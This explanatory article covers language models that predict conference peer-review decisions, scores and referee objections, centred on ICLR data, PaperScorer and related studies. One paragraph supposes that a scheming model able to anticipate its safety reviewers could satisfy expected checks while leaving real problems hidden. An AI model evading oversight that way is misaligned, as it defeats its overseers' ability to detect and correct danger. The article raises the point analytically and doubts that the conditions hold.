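# Language models predicting peer-review outcomes and writing referee reports

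## How peer review works and what a model can be asked to predict

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Each reviewer writes a referee report, or review, which usually gives the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and a score, and which informs the decision to accept or reject. In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals, and they have become very large. One of the leading ones is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In a retrospective on its latest completed round, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. Researchers now train language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict which papers will be accepted. Conferences offer them to authors for early feedback, and a fair number of reviewers use them to write reports,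 sometimes against the rules.

### From submission to decision

Authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviewing. The organisers immediately reject some papers for breaking the rules (a "desk rejection"). Each remaining paper goes to three to five reviewers. The authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how much the result matters. The review form has fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions to the authors, and for numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, the reviewer's confidence and the paper overall. In 2024 and 2025 the overall rating could only be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a reviewer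 with mild doubts about a good paper had to choose between a 6 and an 8.

Once the reviews are out, the authors answer them in a rebuttal. They can also upload a revised paper, and reviewers can change their scores. OpenReview displays only the final scores, but for *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) saved the scores from before and after this stage. In 2025 reviewers left about 75% of scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered 1%. Most of the changes were near the acceptance line. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. Disagreement between reviewers also shrank by 9–10%. Some of that may be persuasion by the authors and some of it conformity, but Kargaran and colleagues could not separate the two without a control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

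An area chair, a senior reviewer, then weighs the paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, keep standards even between them and help decide borderline cases, according to ICLR's guide for the role. Their decisions closely follow the review scores. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a simple statistical model to 28,476 ICLR papers using only the year, the average score and the spread of the scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the model ranked the accepted one higher about 93% of the time.

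Some exceptions are startling. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* lists at least one accepted paper with an average score of 2.5 and at least one rejected paper with a 7.0. But the 2026 round was unusual. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to what it had been before the rebuttal and brought in new area chairs to infer where the discussion would have ended. These changes probably explain some of the gap between scores and decisions that year.

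### Why most of the data come from ICLR

Few conferences publish their rejections, but ICLR publishes nearly everything, including the reviews, the authors' replies, the decisions and the rejected papers. Even withdrawn papers stay in a public list, according to ICLR's author guidelines. A study of this record therefore avoids survivorship bias, the distortion from looking only at accepted papers. Huang's ICLR data for 2017 to 2025 contain 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews.

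ICLR is one conference in one field, so a model trained on its reviews may be poor at predicting what a biology journal will accept. Some recent "human" reviews were also written with help from language models. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran a randomised experiment in 2026 in which some reviewers were banned from using language models and others were allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, which is reassuring for anyone who uses those as data, but a model that learns to imitate the text of recent reviews is in part imitating other models. For its 2027 round, ICLR allows limited help, provided that reviewers who use it also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves.

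### Four different tasks

"Can AI do peer review?" runs together at least four questions, and a system can do well on one of them while failing another.

- **Predicting the decision.** Given the paper, will the conference accept it?
- **Predicting the scores.** What ratings will the reviewers give?
- **Forecasting the objections.** Which specific criticisms will the reviewers raise?
- **Writing a useful review.** What is actually wrong with the paper, and what would improve it?

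Only the last of these has an answer that does not depend on what the reviewers do. ICLR's program chairs, explaining their submission rules for 2027, say that reviewers judge correctness and significance. They consider correctness mostly objective, though checking it can take enormous work, and significance entirely subjective, because it rests on a community's shared taste. Forecasting decisions well requires a feel for that taste, whereas a useful reviewer needs above all to check the work. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) lists verification, gate-keeping and improvement as the three functions of a review. Correctly guessing the decision helps with gate-keeping at most.

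In an invented example, researchers present a way to shrink image-recognition networks and report that the smaller network runs twice as fast with no loss of accuracy. Four reviewers score the paper 6, 6, 6 and 4. They complain that the researchers tried only two datasets and left out a well-known rival method. None notices that the researchers decided how far to shrink the network by checking its accuracy on the test images, which makes the main result look better than it is. The area chair thinks the missing comparison is fatal and rejects the paper.

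Four systems given this paper could each get something different right. A program that prints "reject" for every submission gets the decision right without reading the paper. A score predictor that answers 5.5 gets the average score exactly right but would still mislead its user about the decision, because 5.5 was slightly above the average for accepted papers at ICLR in 2026. A third system lists "too few datasets" and "missing baseline" and so forecasts both objections. That is a real success, but a less impressive one if the same two complaints fit half the submissions, so any measure of overlap has to allow for stock criticisms. The fourth system spots the misuse of the test images, which the referees did not raise. Its review is the most valuable of the four but scores zero as a forecast of theirs.

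Some products already mix forecasting with reviewing. In September 2026 ICLR offered its authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool, a system built on Gemini models that comments on a manuscript before submission. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, describe its purpose as helping authors find issues that human reviewers might flag, which is objection forecasting. The evidence they give is about the tool's usefulness. At ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Their papers may well have improved, but the figure doesn't show whether referees would have noticed the gaps.

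Researchers who receive a forecast of objections can choose how to respond to it. In the case of the shrunken network, a warning in time would let them add a third dataset and the rival method while leaving the inflated result unchanged. They would be acting on a prediction about their reviewers, which is different from both making the prediction and finding flaws in the paper.

Predicting peer review is relevant to AI safety because a model that can anticipate a referee may also be able to anticipate its safety reviewers, the people, teams or systems that examine an AI model, its work or a developer's safety argument for signs of danger. A scheming model, which covertly pursues aims its developers do not share while appearing to comply, could use that ability to satisfy the checks it expects while leaving the real problem in place. For this to happen, the skill would have to carry over from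 referees to safety reviewers, and the model would have to be disposed to use it. Good predictions about conference papers do not establish either condition.

### How often two committees disagree

If the same paper can get different decisions from different reviewers, no forecaster can be right every time. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, measured how often this happens by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%).

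A disagreement rate of 23% sounds tolerable until one looks only at the acceptances. In 2021, by Huang's account of the figures, one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, and they had 99 in common. So 107 papers got in with the first committee alone and 96 with the second alone, which makes the 203 disagreements. Between them the committees handed out 401 acceptances, and the other committee contradicted 203 of those:

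203 / 401 = 50.6%

The other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The proportion was nearly the same in the 2014 experiment, 43 out of 87.

In every disagreement exactly one committee says yes, so each committee on average accepted 11.5% of all papers (half of 23%) against the other's judgement. The two committees in the experiment accepted 22.7% of their 882 papers on average, and dividing 11.5 by 22.7 again gives 50.6% as the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. Using an acceptance rate of about 26% instead gives 44%, which is too low for this experiment. The 26% rate is still a reasonable round figure for the conference, and *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses it to derive a rough ceiling of about 80% on how accurately anyone could predict decisions in an evenly balanced test.

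The two committees agreed on 99 acceptances, compared with about 46 expected if they had chosen at random at the same rates, so the decisions were not random. Rejections were also far more stable than acceptances, partly because there were many more of them. The other committee accepted only about 15% of the papers that one committee rejected. The chairs of the 2014 conference nevertheless drew a stronger conclusion, quoted in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, that reviewing there was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

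ICLR has never run such an experiment at this scale, so Huang estimated what the result would be. The method splits each score into a part due to the paper and a part due to the reviewer, then simulates two new committees for every paper. Paper quality accounted for between 38% and 58% of the variation in the underlying scores, depending on the year, and the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. These disagreement rates are probably a little low. With four reviewers per paper, the method gave a rate of 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, counting only papers that reached a decision. One likely reason is that reviewers see each other's scores before settling their own, so the method counts some of their conformity as agreement about quality.

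The same noise affects the other forecasting tasks. In 2021 the average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.586, so a system whose predictions are far from one set of referees' scores might have been close to another's. Objections are likely to vary in the same way, which is a reason to compare a model's overlap with human reviewers against the overlap between two humans.

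### Measuring a forecast

In this made-up example, a forecaster reads 100 papers and estimates each one's chance of acceptance. It uses only three values to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stated chance of acceptance | Papers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All papers | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The **base rate** is the share of papers that the conference accepts, here 30%. It determines the accuracy of a forecaster that always predicts "reject", which here would be right for 70 papers out of 100. In practice, the base rate depends on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 38.9% of those that reached a decision, because authors withdrew thousands of papers.

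**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of accepted papers classified correctly and the share of rejected papers classified correctly. A forecaster that always predicts "reject" gets 0% of the accepted papers and 100% of the rejected ones right, so it scores 50% however many papers are rejected. If the forecaster in the table predicts "accept" whenever the stated chance is above one half, it correctly classifies 16 of the 30 accepted papers (53%) and 66 of the 70 rejected ones (94%), for a balanced accuracy of 74% and a plain accuracy of 82%. If the 40% group also counts as "accept", plain accuracy falls to 78% while balanced accuracy rises to 79%. Two studies can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders because they report different measures.

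**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require setting a bar. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. The accepted paper scores higher in 1,488 of them and ties in 484, so the AUC is (1,488 + 242) / 2,100, or 0.82. The 93% in Huang's study of scores and decisions is an AUC of 0.933.

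**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right. The forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated. The conference accepted 16 of the 20 papers to which the forecaster gave an 80% chance, and the other two groups also match. If every stated chance were halved, to 40%, 20% and 5%, the ranking would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.82. But the forecaster would no longer be calibrated, and with a threshold of 50% it would predict rejection for every paper.

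Calibration also depends on the mix of accepted and rejected papers. Researchers often test on equal numbers of each, as Konan and colleagues do, so that always guessing "reject" is right only half the time. If one dropped rejected papers at random from the table until 30 remained, the top group would keep its 16 acceptances but lose more than half of its rejections. About 90% of the papers left in that group would be accepted ones, so the forecaster's 80% would be too low.

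## PaperScorer: predicting acceptance from the paper alone

PaperScorer is a family of language models that predict, from the paper alone, whether a machine-learning conference will accept it. Konan and colleagues at Princeton University trained the models on final decisions, without reviews or scores. The best version is right about 68% of the time on ICLR papers, in a test where guessing is right half the time. It beats the general-purpose models they compared it with, though much of its success seems to come from fairly superficial features of the papers.

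### Removing the giveaways

A model can learn to predict acceptance from whether a paper includes its authors' names, without learning anything about research. Once ICLR accepts a paper, the authors upload a final version with their names on it, while rejected papers stay anonymous. In a dataset from the AI Scientist project, which built its own automated reviewer, Konan and colleagues found authors' names in every accepted paper and in 0.6% of the rejected ones, so a program could predict acceptance almost perfectly on that dataset just by checking for names.

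To avoid this, they took the last anonymous version of each ICLR paper before the decision. They removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements and code links, and cut everything from the reference list onwards. They dropped 2024 because they could get only the final versions of accepted papers for that year. Even with the names blanked out, the image-reading model stayed suspiciously accurate on 2024 papers, probably because the final versions had a slightly different page layout. The finished set has 24,888 papers from six years, half accepted and half rejected.

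Some of these papers include revisions from the rebuttal, marked in coloured text. PaperScorer therefore predicts acceptance late in the process, from a version that may already address the reviewers' complaints.

The second dataset comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before or during review. arXiv doesn't record rejections, so Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. This gave them 83,656 papers from many conferences, again half accepted and half rejected. Some of the "rejected" papers may never have been submitted to the conference. And many researchers posted their accepted papers after review, with whatever improvements the reviewers had asked for, which could make the two groups easier to tell apart.

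### From two probabilities to a score

Konan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, by training it further on examples of one task. The main versions have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version gets the paper's text, including tables and formulas but not figures. The other gets an image of each page. Both must answer with a single word, "Accept" or "Reject".

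A language model produces text by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. PaperScorer's acceptance score uses just two of these:

acceptance score = P(Accept) / (P(Accept) + P(Reject))

If the model gives "Accept" a probability of 0.57 and "Reject" 0.38, the score is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.38) = 0.60. After fine-tuning, the model gives other words almost no probability, so the division changes little. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of acceptance.

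### Results

The table gives accuracy and AUC on held-out papers. The held-out ICLR papers are from 2025 and 2026. Each PaperScorer row uses the version trained on the same source as the test papers, except for the reinforcement-learning version, which was trained only on ICLR papers.

| System | ICLR accuracy | ICLR AUC | arXiv accuracy | arXiv AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 0.736 | 77.5% | 0.843 |
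| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 0.721 | 74.2% | 0.815 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, page images | 65.6% | 0.672 | 62.4% | 0.653 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, page images | 65.1% | 0.690 | 68.5% | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 64.4% | 0.681 | 66.0% | 0.695 |
| Claude Code agent | 61.2% | 0.711 | 60.7% | 0.739 |
| Codex agent | 55.3% | 0.667 | 56.2% | 0.683 |
| PaperScorer, text, reinforcement learning | 56.1% | 0.517 | 58.5% | 0.596 |

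PaperScorer beats the best general-purpose model by only 2.7 points on ICLR, and that lead may not have lasted, because newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. On arXiv it leads by 9 points, but it had trained on tens of thousands of papers that Konan and colleagues had labelled in the same imperfect way as the test papers, so it may have learned quirks of the labelling. For papers in the format of AAAI, another large AI conference, its accuracy was near 90%, while the best general models were close to chance. If committees are as inconsistent as the NeurIPS experiments found, 90% is too high to come from predicting their decisions alone.

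GPT-5.5's training data ran late enough to include the 2025 decisions, so it might have memorised some of them. Konan and colleagues tested this by asking the model whether it knew papers' outcomes. It often answered yes, but the outcomes it gave for ICLR papers had a balanced accuracy of 44%, no better than guessing. It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on others.

The two coding agents, which could freely open the text and page images before answering, ranked papers quite well but rejected far too many. Codex, running GPT-5.5, accepted only 10% of ICLR papers in a test where the correct figure was 50%. Its AUC of 0.667 is respectable, so the problem was mostly its threshold for acceptance. Asking a model to be more critical or more lenient doesn't solve this. With Qwen2.5 and an older Gemini model, different prompts changed how many papers the model accepted but left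 accuracy near 50%.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward, also failed. The model wrote out its reasoning eight times for each paper, earning 0.8 for the right decision and 0.2 for the right format. The text version ended up accepting 93% of ICLR papers. Konan and colleagues blame the reward, since a single noisy yes or no gives very little information about which step in a long chain of reasoning was good. The original model's high acceptance rate probably hurt too. The training method compares the eight attempts with each other, but the original model accepted about 99% of papers, so in most groups all eight attempts would agree and there would be little to learn from.

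Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters performed about equally well, but using 3.4 times as much arXiv data raised the image model's accuracy from 71.5% to 77.5%.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. When Konan and colleagues sorted the ICLR papers by human reviewers' ratings, PaperScorer was most accurate on the highest- and lowest-rated papers and close to chance on those in the middle. The general models recognised the lowest-rated papers but did poorly on the rest. One would expect low accuracy on the middle papers, because a different committee would have been most likely to decide differently on them.

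### Where the 80% ceiling comes from

Konan and colleagues derive their ceiling on accuracy in a balanced test by assuming that each paper has its own chance *p* of acceptance by a randomly chosen committee. A forecaster who knew every *p* would still be wrong whenever a committee made the less likely choice. How often that happens depends on how *p* varies from paper to paper.

They take two facts from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The average *p* is the acceptance rate, which they put at 26%. Two committees disagree about a given paper with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which averages 23%, so the average of *p*² is 0.26 − 0.23/2 = 0.145. They then assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and use the averages of *p* and *p*² to determine which curve. With that curve, the best possible forecaster gets 83.3% right at the real acceptance rate and 80.2% right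 on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose that about 12% of papers were certain to get in and the rest each had a chance of roughly 16%. Both averages would stay the same, but the ceiling would fall to 74%. If instead 53% of papers had no chance and the rest each had a 56% chance, the ceiling would rise to 86%. Neither case is realistic, but the experiment alone can't rule out either.

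The other assumptions probably matter less. Replacing the 26% with the committees' actual rate of 22.7% lowers the ceiling to about 79%. The figures also come from a different conference. PaperScorer's own ceiling could be higher because it sees revised papers, and revisions can reveal what a particular set of reviewers wanted, which a forecaster judging the original submission couldn't know. Konan and colleagues call the ceiling a soft reference point. PaperScorer's 68% on ICLR most likely leaves some room for improvement, but how much is uncertain.

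### What the score picks up

Before training any large model, Konan and colleagues tried logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, on counts of things like words, references and figures. It reached 61.1% on ICLR and 62.5% on arXiv. Paper length was the strongest sign of acceptance on both. On ICLR, a varied vocabulary and frequent mentions of figures also predicted acceptance, while long sentences predicted rejection. These simple measurements beat guessing by 11 points on ICLR, compared with 18 for PaperScorer.

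Counting individual words closes more of the gap. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compares the released 3-billion-parameter text version of PaperScorer with a classifier trained on word frequencies and document counts. On the same 1,667 ICLR papers, PaperScorer ranked papers only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.720 against the classifier's 0.700. The classifier takes 7 milliseconds per paper on an ordinary processor.

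The image version doesn't seem to depend on close reading either. Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into a single image. The original Qwen model could read only about 30% of the text in it, compared with 80% from full-size pages, yet accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, to 66.1%. Training and testing the model on papers with their pages in reverse order lowered accuracy by about one point. Konan and colleagues conjecture that much of the signal lies in a paper's overall look, though they can't separate its effect from that of the text that stays readable.

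A long paper with many figures often contains more experiments, and people who take care over their plots may also take care over their controls, so none of this means that acceptance depends on looks. But if the model relies on such signs, it can't tell a careful paper from one that resembles it. It might give a high score to the invented paper from the previous section, whose researchers had tuned their method on the test images.

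Yang and Wang tried to test directly whether missing evidence affects the model's score. For each of 93 papers, they deleted one result that supported a claim in the abstract or introduction from one copy, and a similar amount of background material from another. They found no detectable difference between the two scores. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical uncertainty leaves room for an effect as large as that of a typical rewrite. Also, when one of them inspected 20 of the result deletions, six had damaged the paper in other ways, for example by leaving an empty heading.

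They also tested whether an author could exploit such a predictor. A language model rewrote single paragraphs to be more convincing without changing the facts. The average rewrite changed PaperScorer's score by 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a blank space changed it about half as much. Picking the rewrite with the highest PaperScorer score out of five gained less than two points over picking one at random. Picking with the word-counting classifier was no better than random, even though the two systems rank whole papers similarly. Two versions of PaperScorer also barely agreed on which rewrites were improvements. A model that predicts acceptance decently can therefore be nearly useless as a guide to rewording a paper.

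Rewriting whole sections may have a larger effect. Konan and colleagues let a coding agent revise 30 papers that PaperScorer had scored just below 0.5, one section at a time, with the new score as feedback. The agent could change style and framing but not numerical results. It raised the scores to at most about 0.7, mostly by editing the experiments and discussion. No human reviewers judged whether the new versions were better.

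### Other conferences and later years

PaperScorer loses much of its edge on papers from a source it wasn't trained on, which suggests it hasn't learned what makes research good in general. The image model trained on ICLR gets 64.2% on the arXiv papers, compared with 77.5% for the one trained on arXiv. The arXiv model gets 60.7% on ICLR, compared with 68.3% for the ICLR model. That 60.7% is about the same as logistic regression on surface features, even though the arXiv model was trained on more than three times as many papers as the ICLR model.

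In both directions the model becomes too pessimistic. It identifies most of the rejected papers but only about half of the accepted ones. When Konan and colleagues lowered the bar for acceptance to correct this, the models identified over 88% of accepted papers but under 40% of rejected ones, and accuracy did not improve. The models also rank papers less well when the papers are unfamiliar. The one encouraging result is that the ICLR model reached 73.9% on the ICLR papers within the arXiv set, but there were only 105 of them.

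Accuracy also changes over time. On ICLR papers, the image model fell from 70.9% in 2025 to 66.5% in 2026, even though its training data included other papers from 2026. Without those papers, it scored 62.6% on the 2026 round. Some of the fall may be peculiar to that year, when ICLR reset the scores after reviewers' identities leaked. The average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were only 1.44 points apart in 2026, the smallest gap in the six years. Konan and colleagues say accuracy dropped for all the kinds of systems they tested, but in their own figures GPT-5.5 with page images rose from 61% to 65%. Whatever the cause, anyone using such a predictor would have to retrain it regularly.

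### What an "accept" is worth at a real conference

All these accuracies come from balanced tests, but real conferences reject most submissions. On ICLR papers, the image model correctly classifies 69% of the accepted papers and 67% of the rejected ones. At those rates, if a conference received 1,000 papers and accepted 30%, the model would predict acceptance for 438 papers, and 207 of those (47%) would be papers the conference accepted.

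| | Model predicts "accept" | Model predicts "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 accepted papers | 207 | 93 |
| 700 rejected papers | 231 | 469 |

The model predicts "accept" 438 times and is right 207 times (47%). It predicts "reject" 562 times and is right 469 times (83%). Konan and colleagues also measured these percentages on ICLR papers at the real acceptance rate and got 47% and 82%. The "accept" predictions are right less often because the model misclassifies rejected and accepted papers at about the same rate, and there are more than twice as many rejected papers.

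The model is right for 676 papers out of 1,000, whereas always predicting "reject" would be right for 700. Its predictions still have some use, because a paper it marks "accept" has a 47% chance of acceptance, compared with 30% for all papers, and one it marks "reject" has about a 17% chance. But even a paper marked "accept" is more likely to be rejected than accepted.

To calibrate the probabilities, Konan and colleagues take the logarithm of P(Accept)/P(Reject), divide it by a constant that reduces overconfidence, and add log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the conference's acceptance rate. They then convert the result back into a probability. With the constant they fitted for the ICLR image model, 1.25, and a 30% acceptance rate, a raw score of 0.60 becomes a 37% chance of acceptance. This correction reduces the average gap between predicted and actual acceptance rates on ICLR from about 13 percentage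 points to 2.

The base rate also makes one suggested use of PaperScorer look less valuable. Konan and colleagues gave its prediction to Claude Code before Claude Code reviewed 500 ICLR papers, of which 30% were accepted. Claude Code's accuracy in predicting the decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, but always predicting rejection would have scored 70%. The reviews hardly changed. Another model graded how well they matched the human reviews, and the average grade rose from 4.28 to 4.33 out of 5. Knowing the likely decision seems to help little in forecasting what the referees will object to.

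### AIPR's higher figure

AIPR is a commercial system that reads a manuscript and returns a review with scores from 0 to 100. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports that AIPR achieved an AUC of 0.82 on 300 ICLR papers from 2026, well above PaperScorer's 0.74. AIPR was not trained on acceptance decisions. It prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5.4-mini, to rate qualities such as novelty and rigour, then takes a weighted average of the ratings. Georgantas founded AIPR and has a financial interest in the result, but published the hypotheses and analysis plan before comparing any score with a decision.

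The sample contained 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals. Posters are ordinary accepted papers, and orals are the few that the conference picks for a talk. Orals made up a third of the accepted papers in the sample. According to Paper Copilot, they made up about 4% of those at the conference (223 of 5,340). Reviewers had given orals an average score of 6.4, compared with 5.4 for posters and 4.0 for rejected papers, so orals should be easier than posters to tell from rejected papers. Including so many of them therefore favours AIPR.

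The advantage is small. Georgantas gives the number of papers of each kind in five score bands. A rough calculation from these counts gives an AUC of about 0.79 for posters against rejected papers and 0.84 for orals against rejected papers. With the conference's real mix of posters and orals, the overall AUC would drop by only about 0.01.

A more capable model can't explain the difference either, because GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.65 on ICLR in Konan and colleagues' test. AIPR's elaborate procedure doesn't seem essential, since the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 on 100 of the papers when Georgantas gave it a one-paragraph prompt. More of the difference may come from the inputs and the rating scale. AIPR reads the complete PDF and uses a finer scale, whereas Konan and colleagues cut off the references and appendices and asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which produce many ties.

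Another possibility is that the PDFs contained clues to the decisions. Georgantas says AIPR graded the versions reviewers saw, but Konan and colleagues list the original 2026 submissions as unavailable on OpenReview, and worked from copies downloaded during the rebuttal. If some of AIPR's accepted papers were final versions, the authors' names and the layout could have revealed the decision. Georgantas recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, so someone could check which versions AIPR graded. Until someone does, it would be unwise to conclude that AIPR forecasts decisions better than PaperScorer.

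AIPR's own results support a narrower use, the only one Georgantas claims for it. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers that AIPR scored in the lowest fifth. Among accepted papers, the score barely correlated with the reviewers' ratings (0.11). AIPR gave one rejected paper a 77 for being well written and well executed, while a reviewer called its method "an arguably trivial combination" of existing ones.

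AUC and balanced accuracy differed widely in the study. With GPT-5.4, AIPR's AUC was 0.87 on 100 papers, but its balanced accuracy was 51% when Georgantas counted every score of 60 or more as "accept", because nearly all the papers scored above 60.

### Predicting from the reviews

Predicting acceptance is much easier once the reviews are available. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) compared predictions based on reviewers' scores with predictions based on their written comments, using more than 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025. For the 2025 papers, predicting acceptance whenever the average score was above 5.8 was right 90.65% of the time, and the best trained model reached 91.0%. General-purpose language models given the same scores were right only 76% to 86% of the time.

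From the text alone, Gemini-2.5 Pro scored highest, at 81%, when it read only the lists of weaknesses. Always predicting rejection would have scored about 68%. Prediction was easier in both cases partly because papers withdrawn after review counted as rejected, and authors tend to withdraw when the reviews are bad. Even so, predictions from scores were close to chance for papers whose reviewers disagreed and whose average scores were near the acceptance threshold.

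Wen attributes the gap to politeness. Reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive than negative words, so a reader who judges by tone will overestimate a paper's chances. The rejected papers that looked most like accepted ones often had several fairly good scores and one very low one, and it is easy to miss a single firm objection among compliments. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that text must be less informative, because the trained text classifiers were small and old-fashioned and the large models had no training on the task. A large model fine-tuned on reviews might narrow the gap. The large models' results are also all whole percentages, unlike those of the other systems, which suggests that Wen tested them on far fewer papers.

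The percentages from Wen and PaperScorer aren't comparable, because only PaperScorer's test had equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. AUC is a fairer comparison: 0.74 for PaperScorer, which used only the paper, and 0.93 for Huang's simple model, which used the final scores. Much of what a forecaster can't predict from the paper becomes predictable once its particular referees have scored it.

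## Three models and 300 conference papers: do they raise the referees' objections?

Authors can learn roughly where they stand from a score, but they need the objections to know what the referees want changed. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares human reviews of 300 ICLR papers with reviews by three general-purpose models. The models gave higher scores to accepted papers, but the study didn't test whether the models and the referees raised the same objections to the same papers. Other researchers have counted shared objections. After allowing for the length of the model's review, they mostly find that it has about as much in common with a referee's review as a second referee's does.

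### The scores

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez started with the 224 papers that ICLR chose for talks in 2026. They paired each oral with a poster and a rejected paper on a similar topic, then downloaded 100 papers of each kind. The matching matters because ICLR may accept more papers on some topics than on others, and a model could exploit that.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, without web search. Each model had instructions to act as an ICLR reviewer, along with the conference's reviewing advice. It had to write the usual parts of a review and give a rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 meant slightly below the acceptance threshold and 6 slightly above it. The whole experiment cost about $300.

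| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, posters | Median, orals | AUC, accepted against rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Average of the human referees | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 0.92 |

The AUC column is a rough calculation from the published test statistics, which count the accepted-rejected pairs in which the accepted paper scored higher. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report a sample of 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but their statistics and p-values are consistent only with 100 accepted and 50 rejected. That would make 100 × 50 = 5,000 pairs, so GPT-5.4's statistic of 3,932 would give an AUC of 0.79. The human AUC of 0.92 is close to the 0.93 that Huang found on far more papers, which supports this reading.

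None of the models rated orals significantly higher than posters, though the human referees did. The comparison slightly favors the referees, because ICLR chooses orals partly on their scores and because the human figure averages several reviews, while each model wrote only one. The models also avoided 0 and 10, which left few scores for separating good papers from excellent ones. Gemini was the most generous and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8.

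The accepted papers were probably final versions, since the researchers had to remove the decisions from the PDFs. Names or layout could therefore have revealed the outcome, as in the AI Scientist dataset. A model also would not be expected to mention problems that the authors had already fixed.

### The criticisms

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared the written reviews by converting every weakness into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorting the embeddings into 14 groups. The groups included weak comparisons with rival methods, unclear writing, limited novelty and missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes). Missing comparisons came up more often in the models' reviews, and computing costs came up more often in the human reviews.

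This measures emphasis across all the reviews. A model and the referees could each devote a fifth of their criticisms to missing comparisons without ever making that complaint about the same paper. Testing whether a model anticipates the referees' objections requires comparing their reviews paper by paper.

### Counting shared objections

Researchers usually use language models to split each review into separate points and then to decide which points in two reviews raise the same problem. The second step requires a definition of "same". Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, give the example of two reviewers who both criticise Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because of its colours. Only a lenient definition would count these reviewers as agreeing.

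Suppose that three referees raise 8 different objections to a paper between them, and that a model raises 10 points, 4 of which match.

- **Recall**, the share of the referees' objections that the model raised, is 4/8 = 50%.
- **Precision**, the share of the model's points that a referee also raised, is 4/10 = 40%.

The model's other six points might be mistakes or real flaws that the referees missed.

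Whether 50% is good depends on how well a human would do. If the objections are numbered 1 to 8, referee A raised 1, 2, 3 and 4, referee B raised 1, 5 and 6, and referee C raised 2, 7 and 8. The model matched 1, 2, 5 and 7. Together, B and C made six different objections. Referee A raised two of these (33%) and the model raised four (67%), but the model made ten points and A made only four. Four points picked at random from the model's list would match 1.6 of the six objections on average (27%), which is slightly worse than A.

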